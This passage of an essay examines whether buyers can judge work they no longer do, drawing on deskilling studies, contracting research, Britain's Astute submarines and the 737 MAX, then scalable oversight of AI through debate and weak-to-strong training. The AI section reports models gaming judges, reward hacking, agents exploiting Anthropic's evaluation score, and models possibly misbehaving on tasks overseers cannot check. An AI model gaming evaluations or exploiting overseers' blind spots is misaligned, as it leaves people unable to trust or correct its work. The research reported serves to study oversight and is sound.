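Collins's second test is one of the few records of a person's judgment, rather than performance, getting worse. After the mid-2000s he saw less of the physicists, and by 2015 he had been going to about one meeting a year. He had never done their work, so the knowledge he lost had come from talking to them.

When Collins marked the answers about the underground detector, he thought the physicists had got it wrong. The question was about small changes in gravity that disturb the detector's mirrors. Collins believed these came mostly from wind changing the density of the air above, so a fairly shallow tunnel would avoid them. After many inquiries, he found out that this had been the accepted view ten years earlier. Physicists had since concluded that the air had little effect and that the main problem was ripples in the ground.

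Collins had therefore rejected good work with full confidence. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta* expected good reviewers to make this kind of error rarely, but Collins had been a good reviewer. However, he estimated that he would have given the physicists only about two more points out of 32 if he had kept up with them, and he thought a short conversation could have filled the technical gaps.

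Collins was more troubled by losing his sense of whom to believe. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper that linked his supposed gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility by then. An outsider could not have known this, since the paper looked respectable. By 2015 Collins was becoming an outsider himself. When physicists first discussed what turned out to be a real detection, he saved 104 of their emails, from 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of those people, and a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He thought this kind of knowledge would take years to rebuild.

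A buyer uses similar knowledge when it decides which supplier's engineers to trust. A firm could lose that knowledge just because the people at its suppliers change, even if it keeps excellent technical records.

### Doctors who lean on software

Collins's decline took about ten years, but some evidence suggests that people can get worse at inspection within months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined what happened at four Polish centers after doctors began to use such software routinely. They counted only colonoscopies done without it.

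*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 of these procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This study measured how well doctors find adenomas, which is part of doing a colonoscopy but also a form of inspection, because the doctor has to notice that something is wrong without anyone pointing it out. Finding adenomas is therefore closer to checking a design than typing or juggling is. The doctors had not stopped doing colonoscopies, and had only had help with some of them.

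The drop may have other causes. The researchers did not assign anyone at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Detection fell most at the centers where it had been highest, which surprised the researchers but would be expected if those centers had been partly lucky in the first three months.

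A newer trial in Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian registry does not record adenomas directly, so the researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before using the software and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate rose for three of the six and fell for the other three.

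The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of cases before they had the software, 39.5% while they had it, and 36.3% after it was taken away. But some of them did few procedures in the last phase, and once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were almost the same as at the start.

The studies may disagree partly because of when the researchers measured. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect is temporary. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. If that explains the Polish result, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like but had got used to help and were searching less thoroughly. A firm could presumably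 correct that habit faster than it could replace lost knowledge.

The trial is too small to rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using the software were between 0.76 and 1.12 times what they had been before, with 95% confidence. The equivalent range in the Polish study was 0.53 to 0.89, so the two overlap.

Other results are evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, though some doctors may have been improving anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies.

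### Programmers who supervise

Programmers who delegate to AI are closer to Fiat's engineers, because they hand over the work but still judge it. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of its AI model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that relying on Claude could erode the coding skills they need to supervise it, which the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One said that losing skills would matter mainly because it would make AI harder to use safely, and much less because they could no longer do some work alone. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only somebody with experience would see the problem.

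One of their colleagues thought AI had sped up their own learning. Another said their skills were definitely fading but could come back if needed, and the old experiments on relearning make such a recovery fairly plausible. Some regularly did a task by hand to stay in practice, much as Fiat did with its template cars.

This is evidence that thoughtful people in a good position to notice are worried. But Anthropic didn't measure how well its staff could program without Claude or how well they could find its mistakes. The answers were not anonymous, and people who have lost some judgment may not realize it. One engineer estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of their job. If the Microsoft data are a good guide, this reviewing may help maintain a programmer's judgment, at least for someone who learned to program first. Shen and Tamkin's results are more worrying for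 people who never learned to program.

### How a firm could miss the decline

None of these studies shows how long engineers can still judge designs after they stop doing the work. The claim that they soon lose this ability rests on recollections, such as those of a carmaker's engineer whom Takeishi interviewed. Collins's ten years is closer to a measurement, but it comes from one person who was never an engineer.

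Firms could work out the interval themselves if they noticed their reviewers getting worse, but the usual records may not show the decline. Suppose a supplier submits 100 designs a year, 10 of them seriously flawed. The buyer's reviewers reject 8 of the flawed designs and accept the other 92 designs, of which 2 (2.2%) are flawed. Some years later the supplier is no better, but the reviewers are out of practice and catch only 3 of the 10 flawed designs. They now accept 97 designs, of which 7 (7.2%) are flawed.

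The buyer sees that rejections have fallen from 8 to 3 but does not see the 7, so it naturally concludes that the supplier has improved. It might even reward the supplier with more work and cut the number of reviewers.

The buyer could also be right that the supplier has improved. If only 4 designs in 100 were now flawed, reviewers as good as the old ones would catch about 3 and miss about 1. Either way the buyer rejects 3 designs, and it can only tell the difference when the accepted ones start to fail, which may take years.

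Reviewers who are losing their judgment may also reject sound designs, as Collins did with the physicists' answers. Suppose they catch 3 of the 10 flawed designs and reject 5 sound ones. Rejections stay at 8 a year, so nobody has a reason to ask questions. But 7 of the 92 designs the buyer accepts (7.6%) are now flawed, more than three times the original share.

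## Can tests, contracts or hired experts replace in-house knowledge?

A buyer whose reviewers are losing the ability to judge work might try to depend on them less. It can test the work, make the supplier pay for failures, pay only for results, have suppliers compete, stay with a supplier it trusts, or hire somebody else to judge the work. Firms use all of these methods, and they often work, but each takes some knowledge to set up, and a firm that has stopped doing the work may no longer have that knowledge.

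Acceptance tests are the most obvious substitute for in-house knowledge. The Japanese half-shaft customer relied heavily on tests, but it could write them because it made similar shafts itself. A buyer without that experience can use tests from published standards, which draw on the experience of many other firms. That works well for familiar products, but it would not have helped with the high-strength steel hood, because nobody had needed a vibration test for hoods before.

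### When the buyer cannot tell even afterwards

A car buyer can judge the paint before paying and the handling after a few weeks of driving. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence qualities" for those that remain expensive to judge even after the purchase. A patient whose appendix has been removed, for example, feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. Firms buy many things with credence qualities. If a supplier says a joint needs an expensive steel, and the joint never breaks, the buyer still doesn't know whether a cheaper steel would have been strong enough.

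Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer worked out when such a buyer is safe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). In their basic model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and cannot tell which. A seller diagnoses it, then does either a cheap repair, which fixes only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which fixes either. The seller can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for the expensive repair while doing the cheap one.

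The customer is protected if the seller has to cure the problem (liability) or if the customer can see which repair the seller did (verifiability). This assumes that customers are alike and stay with the seller who made the diagnosis.

Suppose the cheap repair costs a garage $100, the expensive one costs it $400, and half of all customers need each. If the garage is liable, customers can pay a flat $300. The garage keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it does the expensive repair only when the cheap one isn't enough. If the garage is not liable but customers can see what it did, the prices should give it the same profit on both repairs, as $150 and $450 do, so that it gains nothing from a false diagnosis. At $150 and $500, it would earn more from the expensive repair and recommend it every time.

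Both conditions still require the buyer to have some knowledge. To hold the seller liable, the buyer must be able to tell that the problem is still there and prove it. Verifiability only works if the buyer knows roughly what each repair costs the seller, because otherwise it can't tell whether the seller makes the same profit on each one. Japanese carmakers lost that kind of knowledge when they could no longer calculate their suppliers' costs for advanced electronics.

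*The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, later tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Liability made a large difference, but verifiability made little, although the theory predicts that either should be enough. Letting sellers build up a reputation also had little effect. Competition between sellers lowered prices, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. People playing for small sums in a laboratory may behave differently from firms that have lawyers and want future orders. Still, the results are discouraging for a buyer that hopes competition or a long relationship will protect it when it can't judge the work.

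A long relationship might not help, because a supplier that expects years of orders has good reason to avoid only the kinds of cheating that the buyer will eventually discover. Toyota had dealt with Denso for decades and still suspected it of managing its cost information.

### What a warranty has to cover

Liability seems to be the most promising of these substitutes, and buyers usually get it through a warranty. But a badly designed warranty may change nothing. Suppose a supplier can save $20 on each pump by using a cheaper seal, which raises the chance of failure from 1% to 3%. If the warranty pays $500 for a new pump, the cheaper seal adds 2% of $500, or $10, to the supplier's expected costs, so the supplier still gains by using it. If the warranty instead covers the buyer's full loss from a failure, say $5,000, the cheaper seal adds $100 and the supplier will keep the better one.

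But if the buyer can trace only one failure in ten to the pump, the supplier's expected cost is $10 again, and it will go back to the cheap seal. So the buyer has to know what failures cost it and be able to show what caused them. The American half-shaft customer was weak at this kind of diagnosis. The supplier also has to be able to pay, and the buyer has to be willing to make it pay, which was a serious problem for Britain's submarines.

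### Choosing an adviser

A firm that can't judge a design can hire someone who can, but it then has to judge the adviser. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

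A novice can't follow most of the arguments between two experts, but may notice that only one of them has an answer to every objection. Goldman admits that judging experts this way may reward skill in debate. The danger is real, since Collins could answer questions about gravitational waves well enough to fool physicists without being able to do the physics.

Agreement among experts is only useful if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a firm thinks a design is as likely to be sound as unsound, and each adviser is right 70% of the time. If one adviser calls the design sound, the probability that it is sound rises to 70%. If three independent advisers agree, it rises to 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. But if the second and third just repeat the first, it stays at 70%. In a small industry, where most of the advisers may have trained at the same supplier, a firm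 could easily mistake repeated opinions for independent ones.

Track records are the most useful evidence when a novice can check them. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Engineering advice is harder to check because serious failures are rare. Suppose 1 bridge design in 200 is dangerous. A reviewer who approved 50 designs without reading them would still have about a 78% chance (0.995^50) of a clean record. Feedback may not help much either, since people in experiments by Alysandratos and colleagues learned only slowly to choose better experts.

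Goldman concludes that novices sometimes have good grounds for trusting one expert over another, but he doesn't claim they always do.

A firm that hires an adviser therefore has to judge the adviser instead of the design. This is worth doing when the adviser is easier to judge, and that is often true. The supplier's design may be new, while the adviser may have worked for dozens of clients whom the firm can call. The firm can also choose an adviser with nothing to gain from the supplier's success. It is harder to hire someone who knows how this particular part will affect the rest of the firm's product. Becker and Zirpoli doubted that even the people in Fiat's research centers, who understood the components very well, had the knowledge a specific car required.

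### Do contracts work better for firms that know the technology?

If contracts could replace knowledge, a firm would rely on them as readily for work it doesn't understand as for work it does. Mayer and Salomon tested something close to this in *Capabilities, Contractual Hazards, and Governance* (2006), using 405 contracts from 1986 to 1998 at a company they call Compustar, which made mainframe computers and sold computer services. Compustar brought in a subcontractor for about a quarter of the projects and used only its own staff for the rest, but it was responsible to the customer either way.

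Compustar's engineers and managers identified the projects in which relying on a subcontractor was risky. On some, the subcontractor could have demanded better terms halfway through, for example because a mistake could shut down the customer's data center. Economists call this hold-up. On others, a brief and inexpensive inspection would not have revealed the quality of the work. Compustar was reluctant to subcontract in either case, but it was less reluctant to risk hold-up on projects involving its own machines or other mainframes, which it knew extremely well.

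The estimates imply that one source of hold-up reduces a project's chance of going to a subcontractor from 50% to about 11% if the project uses neither of Compustar's strengths, and to about 28% if it uses one. If the problem is instead that the quality of the work is hard to observe, the figures are about 11% and 15%, and the difference between them could easily be random.

Mayer and Salomon suggest, on weak evidence, that even a knowledgeable engineer may be of little use when quality is inherently hard to observe. Neither a contract nor expertise would then protect the buyer, which might have to do the work itself. The coefficient for the effect of expertise on hold-up is 0.64 (standard error 0.22), and the one for hard-to-observe quality is 0.19 (standard error 0.30). The second estimate is so imprecise that the true effects could be equally large.

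The study also measures what Compustar chose to do, not how well the work turned out. Its managers may have been wrong about when it was safe to use a subcontractor. Compustar was most willing to subcontract programming and work on other firms' smaller machines. That makes commercial sense because it had no special skill in those areas, but it was also least equipped to judge that work.

Tiwana and Keil (2007), in *Does peripheral knowledge complement control?*, asked why some firms keep investing in research in fields that they have completely outsourced. One possible answer is that the knowledge they gain helps them control their suppliers. In 59 software outsourcing alliances, it helped when the buyer specified results, but not when the buyer controlled how the supplier worked. Paying by results may therefore demand more of a buyer than it appears to, because the buyer has to decide which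 results to ask for, and that may take more knowledge than checking that a supplier has followed a procedure.

*Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects* (Tiwana and Keil, 2009) compared 57 outsourced software projects with 79 internal ones. Managers tried to use more controls on the outsourced projects, but controls improved performance only in the internal ones. Managers may have understood the internal work better, but they may also just have had more authority over their own colleagues.

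### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried several of these substitutes at once when it bought the Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines. The American research organization RAND described the results in *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study the ministry commissioned to help future managers learn from the program. The study draws on earlier reports and interviews with people who worked on the submarines.

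The ministry had played a large part in designing its earlier nuclear submarines. Hundreds of ministry and navy engineers and designers prepared the initial drawings, and the shipyard at Barrow then did the detailed design. About 50 ministry staff worked at the yard to check that it built the submarines correctly.

In the 1990s the government wanted to shrink its workforce, and the ministry thought the shipyard had made excessive profits on the previous class. It decided that a private company should manage the whole project and have design authority, which includes the power to specify what the design must achieve. The ministry called its new approach "eyes on, hands off". The Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, which had trained many of the ministry's experts, stopped recruiting, and the staff at the yard fell from about 50 to four.

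Competition was supposed to keep the price down. One bidder, VSEL, owned the Barrow yard, which had built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines. The other, GEC Marconi, had never designed a nuclear submarine. The ministry preferred GEC Marconi's bid because it was cheaper and seemed more innovative, but RAND thinks VSEL's costs were more realistic.

GEC Marconi bought the yard during the competition and agreed to keep the two bidding teams apart, so the yard's staff did not see the details of the winning bid until after the ministry awarded the contract. They then realized that the GEC Marconi team had not fully understood how difficult the job would be. The people best able to judge the bid apparently saw the problem fairly quickly, but the rules protecting the competition had stopped them from seeing the bid earlier.

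The ministry also relied on a maximum price. The March 1997 contract, for £2.4 billion, covered the design, the first three submarines and some years of support. GEC Marconi was to pay for any overrun. The price was well below the company's original bid, and the allowance for unexpected problems was cut from £451 million to £133 million.

It was also below the ministry's own estimate of the cost, so ignorance does not fully explain the mistake. There was pressure to sign because an election was coming and people feared that a new government might cancel the program. A buyer with good engineers can still ignore them, as Fiat's purchasing department may have done.

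### What the ministry could not judge

Other mistakes had more to do with missing knowledge. The ministry expected only four of the submarine's 13 major systems to need a new design, but ten were new or extensively modified. It also assumed that three-dimensional design software would greatly reduce the cost, and GEC Marconi agreed in principle. Instead, the software increased the cost, because it needed extensive changes before anyone could design a submarine with it, and few designers in Britain knew how to use such tools. The American submarine builder Electric Boat had already learned this from experience.

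Unlike Fiat's vague specifications, this one was too detailed. It combined 15 broad requirements, such as speed, with about 13,000 technical ones, some of which named particular fasteners. RAND says the detail was partly meant to give a bidder without submarine experience a fair chance. The requirements sometimes conflicted, and the ministry eventually cut them to about 3,000. This suggests that a long specification can be a poor substitute for knowing which requirements matter.

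The contract paid the yard for visible progress, such as the volume of pipe, cable and ventilation it installed. So the yard installed them before the design was finished, and later had to rip some out. These milestones were easy to measure but were a bad guide to whether the submarine was getting closer to completion.

Acceptance tests came too late to help. According to RAND, planning for them did not begin until about five years after the ministry signed the contract, and no one had linked each requirement to a test. When the problems emerged in August 2002, the submarines were over three years behind schedule and several hundred million pounds over budget. The ministry had not foreseen this, because it had few people at the yard and nobody had set up an effective system for tracking progress.

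In December 2003 the ministry removed the maximum price and added about £430 million to the contract, while BAE Systems, which had taken over from GEC Marconi, agreed to absorb about £250 million. The company did suffer for its mistakes. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2003* (2004) put the combined overruns on Astute and the Nimrod aircraft, another BAE Systems project, at £1,541 million for the ministry and £1,050 million for the company. But Britain needed submarines and the company owned the yard that built them, so the ministry could not hold it to the price and let it fail. The maximum price had also discouraged the ministry from requesting design changes, which it would have had to pay for.

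### Help from Electric Boat

In 2003 the ministry asked for Electric Boat's help through an agreement with the US government. About 100 of the company's designers and managers joined the program, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the others in the United States. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings, taught the yard how to fit out large sections of the hull more efficiently and helped write a master plan. One of them eventually became the Astute project director at BAE Systems. The design started to make progress. RAND attributes this to the Americans, but also to the contractor's growing experience and the ministry's closer involvement.

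This is a good example of hired experts succeeding, and the ministry did not need to know how to design a submarine to choose them. Electric Boat had built working submarines for the US Navy, a record anyone could check. However, few buyers can find an adviser with such a record and no competing bid, and the ministry looked for one only after it had recognized that the project was in trouble. Electric Boat's staff also did much of the design work themselves, so their success is weaker evidence that outsiders can take over the job of judging.

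### Other causes of the delay

The Astute program would probably have struggled even if the ministry had kept all of its engineers. The contract began almost 20 years after the previous class of submarine was designed. By then, employment at the yard in Barrow had dropped from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many suppliers had left the business. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. GEC Marconi's designers worked near London, far from the yard. Inflation was higher than the contract allowed for.

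Officials gave different explanations at different times. In July 2003 the defence minister Adam Ingram told Parliament that the cost increase came from joint decisions by the ministry and the company about computer-aided design, and that none of it came from changed specifications (Hansard, 2003). Some of the later increases were unrelated to anyone's ability to judge a submarine. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence*, a summary of its 2011 audit, said that central planning decisions, including one to delay Astute, had been the biggest cause of cost growth across the ministry's largest projects for three years running.

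RAND blames most of the trouble on the long gap between submarines and on the transfer of responsibility to companies that were not ready for it, but does not estimate how much of the cost came from each. The gap would have hurt the ministry's engineers too, since they would have had no submarines to design.

By 2015 the forecast cost of the first three submarines had risen 58%, from £2,233 million to £3,536 million, and the first had entered service 58 months late, according to the National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2015 and the Equipment Plan 2015 2025* (2015). The ministry still expected these submarines to meet all nine of their key performance measures. Similarly, Fiat's cars mostly worked in the end but took too much time and money to develop.

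The later submarines are a rough test of whether regaining control was enough. The ministry took back design authority for the fourth to seventh boats and increased its staff at the yard to more than 30. In 2015 the forecast costs of the fifth, sixth and seventh were slightly below the approved amounts, but the ministry's procurement organization was warning of risks to the schedule. The ministry then expected the sixth, HMS Agamemnon, to enter service in May 2022, but its sea trials did not start until September 2026 (Allison, 2026, *Powerful new British nuclear attack submarine starts trials*). Better oversight may have prevented something worse, but it did not keep the program on time.

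### The Boeing 737 MAX

A buyer or regulator can also rely on the maker's own engineers to check the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that new airliners are safe, and it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. A good argument for this is that nobody knows an aircraft as well as the people who designed it.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, using the reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty readings triggered the software, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In October 2019, an international panel that the FAA had asked to review the certification reported that the agency had known too little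 about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

The FAA may have had the expertise to see the danger. Its engineers knew that sensors fail, and might well have objected if they had understood how much the software could do. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. So the problem was partly dishonesty, which more engineers would not necessarily have exposed. But if the FAA had examined the system itself, it would have depended less on what those two pilots told it.

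### The "intelligent customer" rule

A company that runs a nuclear site in Britain may hire contractors, but it remains responsible for safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation requires it to be an "intelligent customer" for their work. Under the regulator's guidance, the company should know what it needs and why it needs a contractor, specify the work, supervise it, and review the results technically before, during and after they are put into use. The regulator also expects the company to keep enough capable staff of its own to do this.

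RAND recommends much the same for submarines. It says the ministry should be an intelligent customer, which understands the consequences of its decisions, and an informed customer, which knows how its projects are going. The ministry was neither, because it had four people at the yard and no effective way to track progress.

The nuclear rule is a compromise between the two views of how much expertise judging takes. A company doesn't have to be able to do its contractors' work, which fits the view that judging can take less expertise than doing. But it must be able to review the work technically, so it can't rely only on a warranty or the contractor's word. The tasks the company must be able to do are close to the lower rungs of Fine and Whitney's ladder, with supervision added.

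The rule doesn't specify how staff can learn to review work they have never done, or keep that ability once they stop doing the work. A company could have the right number of engineers with the right qualifications and still approve bad designs. The regulator's inspectors can question those engineers and look at what they have approved, which is more scrutiny than a carmaker's reviewers usually get. But the inspectors also need to understand the technology to tell a good review from a poor one.

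## Can people judge AI work they could not do themselves?

An inspector at a nuclear site can at least question engineers who understand the work. Increasingly, people who use AI have to judge work that nobody around them could have done. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to help people judge AI work that they could not do themselves or could not check unaided.

The problem starts in training, where a widely used method has people rate a model's answers and then trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike expects this to fail once models take on tasks that people can't reliably evaluate, because progress in AI makes the tasks harder without making people better judges of them.

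Leike's answer starts from the premise that evaluation is easier than generation. If a model writes an entire code base, a person reading it will miss many of the bugs. But a second model can point to one line and supply an input that makes the program fail, and the person only has to run the program on that input to check this. Leike thinks the premise also holds for academic research, including AI safety research. He grants some exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than breaking the code. Wentworth's objections to the premise also apply here.

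He would then repeat the process. People would train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, such as confirming a bug. With its help, they could judge harder work, such as a code base, and so train a better assistant for still harder work. The main difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. A model might learn to recognize tasks its overseers cannot judge and behave in ways they don't want on those tasks.

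### Critics, debaters and weak teachers

The model that points out bugs is an example of critique. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But like Goldman's novice choosing between two experts, the judge may reward skill in argument rather than the correct answer.

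In the third method, weak-to-strong training, a weaker judge labels a set of examples without an argument to follow, and developers train a stronger model on the labels. They hope the stronger model will learn what the judge was trying to identify instead of copying the judge's mistakes.

All three are awkward to test because the experimenter needs tasks that the judge cannot evaluate, but must also know the right answers to score the judge. Experimenters can let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, have ordinary people judge answers on specialist subjects, or use a weaker AI model as the judge. Leike's favorite test is to plant a flaw in a good answer and see whether people find it with the method's help.

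None of these fully reproduces the real problem. A judge who has not read a text lacks some facts but can follow an argument about it once a debater quotes the relevant passage, while a judge of a far more capable system may not be able to follow the argument at all. The type of gap between judge and debaters also seems to affect the results. In the experiments of 2022 to 2024, debate mostly helped when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, and gave no consistent benefit when they did not.

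### How well people judge a debate

A newer experiment with people did not use a hidden text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a wrong general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. A person who thinks this will tend to believe that US policy in the 1970s supported only exploratory research, when in fact it constrained an existing market.

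Each judge chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

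So the debate corrected some mistaken judges, but the group still did not judge well. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If 92 people guessed by tossing a coin, 53 or more would be right about 9% of the time. The comparison with the single adviser is also less clear than it looks, because the two groups were 8.9 percentage points apart after the sessions, with a standard error of about 7.6 points.

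Larger samples from the same experiments are more encouraging. When Carro and colleagues added the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Among judges who were at least 85% confident, it was 75%, though they made up only 27.6% of the total. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. An overseer could therefore pool several judges' answers and act only on confident verdicts, but accuracy would still be too low for a carmaker to approve a brake design this way.

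An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped judges assess claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Human judges who read a debate were right 70.1% of the time.

### When people know which answer the AI prefers

In these debates, nobody told the judges which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. But a buyer usually knows which design the supplier recommends and expects the supplier to be right most of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people in that position.

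Researchers gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants guessed an answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly and one incorrectly, and the researchers had picked the questions for this reason.

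Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

It is possible to work out where they went wrong. The model had given the wrong answer to 192 of the 768 questions, and people ended up right on 72 of those. For their overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have got about 103 of the other 576 wrong, although the model had them right. They gained 72 correct answers by departing from the model and lost about 103. Judges who reject sound work can do more harm than judges who wave everything through, at least when the supplier is good and every mistake costs the same. (If accepting a bad answer could kill someone, catching 72 errors might be well worth 103 false alarms.)

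Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others'. They were more accurate specifically when the model was wrong, which partly supports debate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. In 40 of them, the person had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the truth together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. Models newer than the GPT-3.5 used here probably contradict themselves less often, which would take away the main way these people caught errors.

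Checking answers online did not reliably help either. In a second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's long answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

These results are less encouraging than those of a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and people working without it. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer questions of fact correctly. Participants who used the chatbot may just have answered the questions they knew and accepted its answers to the rest. That strategy requires no skill at judging answers, and it stops beating the chatbot alone when the chatbot can correctly answer every question its user can.

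### Letting weaker AI do the judging

People are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to act as judges. Carro and colleagues tested eight models in this role, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. It also seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they were not much like a judge who could not do the work themselves. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges given human profiles and beliefs were more reliable than people, and were right 78.5% of the time after a debate.

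Developers can also use debates to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task well. Carro and colleagues report the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite work in which debaters trained on mathematics problems became more accurate but learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

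Oversight that works now may also fail as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared oversight methods in four games, including one involving hidden weaknesses in code. For a given gap in skill, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but with every method the overseer's chances fell as the other side grew stronger.

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model teaches a strong one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* measured how much of the strong model's ability this training preserves. Suppose the teacher scores 60% on a test, and the student would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the student scores 75% after learning from the teacher's answers instead, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75, of the gap.

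Two human researchers spent seven days improving the best existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000. This suggests that a student can learn far more than its teacher knows. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production.

The experiment also shows how AI can do research that people only partly follow. The people in charge did not need to understand each idea, because they could judge the results by a score. But they had to know the right answers to calculate that score, and the agents found ways to game it that Anthropic had not anticipated. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in such research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. For a firm, designing evaluations corresponds to writing the specification.

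### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics has gone furthest in letting people check work they could not have done themselves. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof has been checked against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Computers do the checking because there are so many steps. People, and now AI models, write these proofs in languages such as Lean.

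On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

Dozens of people had compiled the code, meaning that Lean processed all of it without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged 175,187 modules and no failures. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Volunteers then exported the proof as plain data, so that no malicious code in it could interfere, and ran it through several proof checkers, one of which took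 less than half an hour.

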